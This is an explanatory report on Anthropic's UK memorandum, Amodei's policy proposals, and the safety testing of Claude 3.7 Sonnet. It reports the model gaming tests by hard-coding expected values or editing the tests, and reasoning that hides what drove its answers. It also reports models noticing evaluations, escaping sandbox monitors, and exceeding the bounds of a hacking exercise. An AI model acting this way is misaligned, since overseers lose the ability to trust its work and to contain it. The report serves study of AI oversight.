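Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it was vague, but its own agreement with Anthropic was not much more specific. Amodei and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed the agreement on 13 February. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and to continue joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Other possible areas of cooperation included science, support for start-ups, the supply chain for advanced AI, and use of the Economic Index to inform policy.

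The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding". It contains no budget, deadline or promise of a contract, and it gives the government no new power over Anthropic's models. The research was to run through the AI Security Institute, which had been the AI Safety Institute until that week. CSIS saw the new name as another sign that governments were playing down safety, although the institute's research with Anthropic was to continue.

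The plan for public services led to a project for GOV.UK, the government's website. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had chosen it to build an assistant for the site, beginning with help for people looking for work. This made Britain a customer of Anthropic as well as a tester of its products. The two roles could conflict, since a customer wants the product to succeed, while a tester should be willing to report that it is unsafe.

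### What governments took up

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The organisers set up seven working groups, including one on safe and trusted AI and one on human capital. Security and jobs were therefore on the agenda, but not at the top as Amodei had asked, and no group dealt with keeping advanced chips from authoritarian states.

Amodei had more success with American states. His mid-2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists transparency laws that Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois. He credited existing US export controls with much of America's lead in AI and wanted Congress to tighten them. He was still asking governments to collect better statistics on jobs, and had added proposals for wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for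 labour.

By then Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He attributed his change of view to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed laws might have imposed useless requirements while missing the real dangers. He thereby conceded part of Vance's case against hasty regulation, at least for those years.

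When the US government suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, it showed that it could already stop a model, but it used export controls, which were not designed for judging whether a model is safe. Amodei wanted a power to stop models that was limited to the four dangers he had identified and protected against political favouritism. Such limits would matter to any developer, especially one that publicly criticises governments.

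His forecast has moved slightly later. In the mid-2026 essay he expected the "country of geniuses" if current trends lasted "only a year or two longer", or roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028. The early end of his original range has almost passed, though he had said only "possibly". He never gave a test for whether the forecast has come true.

By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. But people had become the bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. AI that needs this much checking is not yet what Amodei described, but his latest date of 2030 looks much more plausible than it did in Paris.

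## Was Claude 3.7 Sonnet safe to release? The model, its safety tests and Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet thirteen days after Dario Amodei's statement about Paris. The company had already decided for itself whether the model had the sort of dangerous capabilities he wanted governments to help measure.

### What was new about the model

Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined ordinary and reasoning modes in one model, while OpenAI and DeepSeek offered separate models for reasoning. Anthropic called it the first hybrid reasoning model on the market in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). In standard mode it answered at once, and in extended thinking mode it showed its reasoning in a separate section above the answer. To find the chance of rolling at least one six with three dice, for example, it worked out the chance of rolling none (125 in 216) and subtracted that from 1 to get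 about 42%. Anthropic trained it to reason this way by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

Developers using the API could set a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens the model could use for reasoning, up to its output limit of 128,000. Thinking tokens cost the same as other output, $15 per million, so a budget of 10,000 added at most 15 cents to the price of an answer. Free users got only the standard mode.

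Anthropic advertised the model mainly for programming. Its main evidence was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, where a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. Only 489 of the problems ran on Anthropic's machines, and the model solved 63.7% of those, or 62.3% of all 500 if the other 11 count as failures. Anthropic also published a score of 70.3% on the 489 problems, but for that score the model made many parallel attempts at each one. Software discarded the attempts that broke the project's visible tests, and a scoring model picked the highest-ranked of the rest. A programmer who asked once should have expected a success rate closer to 62%.

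### The case for release, and the warning signs

Anthropic tested six versions of the model during training, including two helpful-only ones. Some versions did better on biology and others on hacking or programming, so the company gave its decision makers the highest score any version reached on each test. This was strict, because no single version had all of those scores. The first results were hard to interpret, and the Frontier Red Team and its internal critics argued for several extra rounds. Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds and released it under ASL-2.

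| Test | Result | Level set as a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People planning to acquire a bioweapon with the model's help | 50% and 57% on average | 80% |
| Long virology tasks done by the model alone | 69.7% | 80% (under 50% would have ruled out ASL-3) |
| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Software problems needing over an hour of human work | 23% | 50% |
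| Removing near-duplicates from a data file | 4 of 30 attempts | 6 of 30 attempts |

The figures in the first row come from two controlled trials, one with Anthropic employees and one with outside participants from a company called Sepal. Each person had 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control groups had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and the employees averaged 27% and 57%.

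The model therefore raised people's scores by a factor of about 2.1 in both groups. Anthropic's analysis treated a factor of up to 2.8 as acceptable and a factor of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. One employee with the model scored 91%, but every plan in the trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail. These results are Anthropic's best evidence that the model was safe to release under ASL-2.

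The factor of 2.1 is less reassuring than it looks. Scores stop at 100%, so a group that starts at 24% can improve by a factor of at most 4.2, and no result could have reached 5. The ranges were also wide. The outside group averaged 50% with the model, plus or minus 21 points. If that range describes the uncertainty in the average, the true factor could have been about 3.0, above the acceptable level. Anthropic also did not repeat the trials on the final model. It checked only that the final model's scores on automated tests were in line with those of the version used in the trials.

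However, to turn a written plan into a weapon, an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which these trials did not test. Most of the experts Anthropic consulted thought such skill mattered, though some thought its importance was overstated.

Other biology tests were already becoming less reassuring. The model scored 69.7% on the virology tasks, in a middle range that neither ruled out ASL-3 nor confirmed it. Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor beat the human baseline on a test of virology questions with images. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own, although its jailbreaking challenge earlier that month had been entirely about chemical weapons. It relied on analysis from the American and British institutes for chemical risks, and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks.

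Anthropic disclosed most of this itself, and warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. The warning proved accurate, and Anthropic acted on it by releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that Opus 4 was past the CBRN threshold, but it could no longer rule it out, which was enough under its policy to apply ASL-3. Still, within three months Anthropic went from calling its model "sufficiently far away" to being unable to rule out that the next one had crossed the threshold, which suggests that the margin in February was thin.

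### Fewer refusals, and code that cheated

Anthropic also made the model more willing to answer. To train it, the company generated pairs of answers to prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous. It preferred the more helpful answer unless either one broke its rules, in which case it preferred the one that broke them less. The model refused unnecessarily 45% less often than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in standard mode, and 31% less often in extended thinking mode.

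On one set of prompts, chosen separately from the training data, unnecessary refusals fell from 22.8% of answers to 12.5%. Answers that broke the rules rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, still a small share but three times the earlier rate, and the 45% figure doesn't reflect that increase. The trade was probably good for most requests, since the model still refused nearly all the prompts it should have. For the few subjects where one answer could do great harm, it meant relying more on the classifiers to block harmful answers.

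The testers also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated at programming. After failing several times to find a general solution, it might write code that returned only the values the tests expected, or change the tests to match its faulty output. For example, if a function should add any two numbers but the test checks only that 2 and 3 make 5, code that always returns 5 would pass.

In one experiment, the model had to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. It made the program seven times faster, compared with four times for the human reference solution, and every test passed. It then kept changing the program and broke some of the calculations. It wrote in the numbers needed to pass the tests instead of returning to the working version, and its final program was slower than its earlier one.

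Anthropic traced the habit to reward hacking, in which a model learns a shortcut during reinforcement learning because the shortcut earns a good score. Ordinary user testing missed the behaviour, but automated classifiers found it in the training records. Anthropic changed the training before launch, which made the behaviour much rarer but did not end it.

### Should users see the reasoning?

Anthropic first noticed some of the cheating by monitoring what the model wrote while thinking, which might seem a good argument for making a model's reasoning readable. The company gave other reasons for showing the reasoning to users: they could check how the model had reached a conclusion and write better prompts, and outside researchers could study it.

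All of this works better if the reasoning includes whatever drove the answer. To test that, Anthropic gave the model multiple-choice questions twice, once as normal and once with a clue that pointed to a particular answer. The clue might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured C, or a piece of the grading code that revealed the correct option. If the model switched to the answer in the clue, the clue had probably caused the switch, and honest reasoning ought to mention it. Anthropic defined faithfulness as

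$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[r_c \text{ names the clue as the cause}] \,\big|\, a_u \neq t,\ a_c = t\big]$$

where $t$ is the answer the clue points to, $a_u$ and $a_c$ are the model's answers without and with the clue, and $r_c$ is the reasoning it writes with the clue. The score is thus the share of switches that the model explains. If a clue changed 200 answers and the reasoning admitted it for 60 of them, the score would be 0.30.

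That was the model's average on a broad test of general knowledge, and its average on a harder set of science questions was 0.19. The type of clue made a large difference. The model credited another person's suggestion in 67% of cases on the easier test and 55% on the harder one, but it never admitted to using the grading code. The grading code result is the worst in the set for safety, because using the grader's answer is the same sort of shortcut as writing code to fit a test.

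Multiple-choice questions may be a harsh test, though, because a model can take an answer from a clue without any intermediate steps. Cheating on a long programming task takes planning, and the model often labelled its special cases in comments. Anthropic also cautioned that failing to mention a clue does not make a model deceptive, but it accepted that reading the reasoning could not be the only defence. Its classifiers, which could only detect deception that the model had written down, found signs of it in the reasoning of 0.37% of 9,833 conversations. In one, the model planned to invent scientific references and then presented them as real.

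One argument against showing the reasoning to the public is that it could help people misuse the model. Anthropic had anecdotal evidence that attackers find jailbreaks more easily when they can see a model's reasoning about a request, and it used a classifier to hide harmful passages. It also noted that users tend to trust answers more when they can see the reasoning. That trust is useful if the reasoning is complete, but the model's faithfulness scores were 0.30 and 0.19, so the reasoning could easily mislead users.

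Safety monitoring doesn't require showing a model's reasoning to the public, since a developer or an outside evaluator can read it in full privately. Anthropic later moved some way in this direction, starting with the Claude 4 models, by having a smaller model summarise long reasoning for users. METR got access to raw reasoning at some of the leading companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

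By the end of 2026, it was less clear how much even private readers could learn. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One such property is a model's need to write down its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models could also leave specified subjects out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

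These results weaken the defence of visible reasoning based on long tasks. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing out its reasoning, it can also plan a more complicated shortcut without revealing it there. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), and expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

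Monitoring a model's actions without reading its reasoning also became less reliable. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's genuine attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

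Evaluators can still learn things from the written reasoning that they could not easily learn otherwise. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This is a problem for anyone relying on safety tests, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats monitoring as a core part of overseeing AI agents because developers cannot yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended. The evidence favours keeping the reasoning readable for evaluators, but it gives much weaker support to a company's claim that clean reasoning proves a model is safe.

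### Could Anthropic judge its own model?

The two co-founders who approved Claude 3.7 Sonnet for release had to judge ambiguous test results when Anthropic had no other reasoning model to sell. Even when acting in good faith, people in that position may find it easier to accept a reassuring interpretation.

The American and British institutes tested the model before release under voluntary agreements, and Anthropic sent its capability report to them and to METR for comment. Anthropic used the institutes' analysis in its ASL decision but did not report their findings in the system card, so readers could not check whether those findings contradicted its conclusion.

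Outside review became more public after that. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR saw unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence. It warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to manipulate the review.

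In May 2026, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, saying that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence about risk because of the sample size and the wording of the questions.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety evidence would help attackers or competitors if published, so trusted outsiders should see it and report their conclusions. Evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. METR placed six people in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools, and Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that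 the company could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and state where redactions affected them. This is an improvement on 2025, because someone outside the company has now seen the evidence and can contradict the company. But the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and cannot check METR's reasoning in detail.

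METR's conclusions that autumn closely resembled the dispute over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company can thus be right that a model's risk is low and still be too lenient in placing it below the threshold. This matters because the threshold is supposed to trigger precautions before the danger arrives.

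Government testing also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. In September 2026, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had, for the first time, released a model without sending it to the institute (AISI). AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release. A month before the Mythos 5.1 release, AISI had published an uncomfortable finding about an earlier model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of AISI's 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The incident shows why outside testing is useful, but also that the tests need careful containment.

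Outsiders still cannot stop a release, but these arrangements make it more embarrassing for Anthropic to ignore a bad result. That is a meaningful check on a company that markets itself partly on safety, though a weak one if a rival is about to launch a better model.

### Claude Code

Anthropic launched Claude Code alongside the model as a limited research preview. It ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A programmer could describe a bug in ordinary language, and Claude Code would search the project, edit the relevant files, write and run tests, and commit the change (save it to the project's history). It could also push the result to GitHub, where many teams store their code. Earlier chat assistants mostly suggested code for people to copy and paste.

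Anthropic reported that in early testing Claude Code had finished tasks in one pass that would normally take more than 45 minutes by hand. It did not report how many tasks it had tried, how many had failed, or how long people spent checking the results. Checking mattered because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the tool, sometimes wrote code just to pass the tests. Anthropic advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files.

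The preview became one of Anthropic's main products. The company opened it to everyone in May 2025, and by November its annualized revenue had reached $1 billion. Inside Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged, or added to the shared codebase, was steady from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic found, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company considered this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

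That uncertainty also affects Anthropic's safety decisions, which depend partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Engineers could merge far more code without research advancing any faster, so eightfold growth in code doesn't necessarily mean a dramatic speedup.
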